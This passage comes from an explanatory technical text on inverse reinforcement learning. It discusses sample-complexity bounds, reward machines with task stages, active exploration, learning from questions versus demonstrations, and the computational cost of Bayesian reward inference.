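For an environment the size of the patrol grid, with 16 states, four actions and runs of 20 steps, the formula gives a lower bound of about 27,500 samples when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Metelli and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simple program that samples every combination equally often, and it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In this example, however, the upper limit is about 4.5 billion samples, more than 160,000 times the lower bound. The theory would therefore not help anyone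 plan an experiment, but it does describe how the need for data grows. When there are many states, for instance, doubling their number roughly quadruples the lower bound.

The bound also assumes that the program already knows the expert's policy and has to learn only how the environment works. It therefore doesn't apply to the number of demonstrations. Bayesian IRL usually starts with a model of the environment, so the bound doesn't limit it.

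If the expert is optimal, she takes only actions that are among the best in each state, so the observer needs to know only which actions she ever takes there. This can still require many observations. For example, if she takes one of the equally good actions on average once in 100 visits to a state, the observer needs about 300 visits for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a worst-case lower bound that grows as n log n for n states, when the program estimates the transition probabilities from observed trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) allows the observer to learn from imperfect experts as well. Even with these additional experts, its worst-case bound still grows with the square of the number of states.

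#### Do the bounds cover tasks with stages?

Metelli and colleagues use "stage" to mean a time step rather than part of a task. Their rewards can depend on the state, the action and the time, but not on which parts of a task have been done, such as whether someone has wiped the table.

If a designer supplies the stages, the observer can treat each pair of state and stage as a single state. A patrol with 16 states and four stages then has 64 states, and the upper bound applies with that number. The lower bound may not apply, because the observer already knows how the stages change and so has less to learn than in an arbitrary environment with 64 states. Neither bound covers an observer who has to discover the stages.

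The upper limit also depends on every combination of state, action and time having its own reward, but in a reward machine, many combinations share one. Metelli and colleagues show that this kind of restriction can make small errors matter much more.

In one example, an expert chooses between an action that leads to a particular outcome with probability just above one half and another that leads to it with probability exactly one half. If she chooses the first, and rewards depend only on outcomes, she must like that outcome at least as much as the other outcome. But if sampling error puts the estimated probability just below one half, the observer concludes the opposite. (The printed inequality is reversed.) If the observer allows rewards for actions, a tiny bonus for the first action could explain the choice, so a small error in the probability would cause only a small error in the reward.

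The example uses rewards that depend on states, not reward machines. Still, it shows that reducing the number of unknown rewards by adding structure does not always make the answer less sensitive to errors.

### Getting more from each observation

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that can reach a state only by moving through the environment. At each state the program visits, an expert recommends an action. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects. The expert may recommend the path to a carrot even though she would prefer the treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The program cannot interpret her recommendation until it has explored the paths.

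Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, estimates the uncertainty in each reward and plans a route through the places where more observations would help most. It ignores regions that no plausibly optimal policy would visit. The uncertainty in a reward falls roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many visits. Lindner and colleagues report that in simulations, AceIRL did significantly better than simpler ways of exploring.

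#### Choosing the environment

An observer can also change the setting in which a person acts. In Chou and colleagues' second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back for coffee, which revealed an order that was not visible in the first plan.

In the example of the plates in the cupboard beside the table, moving the plates greatly reduces the data needed. A host with a "plates first" rule lays the plates first on 95 per cent of evenings, and a host without one does so on 90 per cent because it is convenient. Starting from even odds, it takes 56 evenings with the plates first to favour the rule by 20 to 1. If the observer moves the plates to another room, and a host without the rule then lays them first on only 10 per cent of evenings, two evenings with the plates first favour the rule by about 90 to 1.

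Choosing which behaviour to examine has a similar effect. When Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay's later program chose which histories to compare, only correct machines remained in 29 of 30 patrol trials.

#### Questions and failures

If people put the fork down before the spoon in 67 of 71 demonstrations, an observer has to watch about 18 demonstrations on average to see an exception. A robot that puts the spoon down first and asks whether that order is acceptable can find out from one answer.

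Questions are less efficient for finding a rule from scratch. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of equally plausible candidates, so identifying one of the roughly 200 million combinations in the dinner-table template would take at least 28 answers in the worst case. A demonstration can provide more information. For example, one recording of eight subtasks rules out all but one of the 40,320 possible fixed orders. It therefore makes sense to start with demonstrations and use questions to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

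A rejected order is most informative when it is close to an accepted one. Suppose an observer knows that the order a, b, c, d, e is acceptable. If someone rejects the reverse order, the observer learns only that at least one of ten possible ordering rules, one for each pair, must hold. If someone rejects b, a, c, d, e, the observer learns that a must come before b, because only that pair has changed places. Four such rejections, one for each neighbouring pair, would prove that the whole order is compulsory. If the reverse order is acceptable, however, all ten rules are ruled out.

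Labels help some learners more than others. The recurrent networks in the air-combat test received labelled successes and failures but performed poorly even on their training exercises. Ankit Shah and colleagues concluded that the small dataset was not the only cause.

### When the computer is the limit

Even with enough data, a program can fail to find the answer. Most of the running time in Bayesian IRL goes into computing Q-values. Value iteration, a standard way to compute them, repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

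With a discount factor of 0.99, each sweep of value iteration through the states is guaranteed to reduce the error by only 1 per cent, so reducing it 1,000-fold can take about 690 sweeps. A random walk that tried 10,000 reward functions would then need almost seven million sweeps if it started from scratch each time. PolicyWalk avoids starting from scratch, as do Cundy and Filan in their taxi test, where they start value iteration from the previous values.

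In Cundy and Filan's Wikipedia test, planning for each possible target still took by far the most computation. They could do it in advance because only the target was unknown. They also left out paths of more than 20 steps, which caused computing difficulties but made up less than 0.3 per cent of the data.

ValueWalk, which samples the Q-values first, can convert them into rewards with

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b),

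where T is the transition probability. This takes one sweep instead of hundreds. Bajgar and colleagues' neural method does without the random walk altogether. Stages add to the cost of planning. If a known machine has four stages, each sweep has four times as many state-stage pairs to update, and if the machine is unknown, the program also has to search through possible machines.

The logic solver in Shehab and colleagues' method took less than three seconds to search in the hallway task, even with 241,435 constraints. Preparing the constraints took much longer, which is why ignoring repeated labels made the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster in the patrol task.

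A failed search for formulas can look like a shortage of data. Ankit Shah and colleagues found that, with the forest prior, their program had not recovered a fixed order of four points after 30 demonstrations. But a calculation from their printed model suggests that 30 demonstrations were enough. The closest alternative formula leaves only the last two points unordered. The prior favours this alternative by 10 to 1, but clause counting favours the full order by a factor of 2 per demonstration, or about a billion after 30. Under exact inference, the full order would therefore be more than 100 million times as probable as the alternative.

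If the code matched the printed model, the random walk must have missed the best formula. It drew 10,000 samples regardless of the number of demonstrations, so recording more demonstrations would not have solved the problem.
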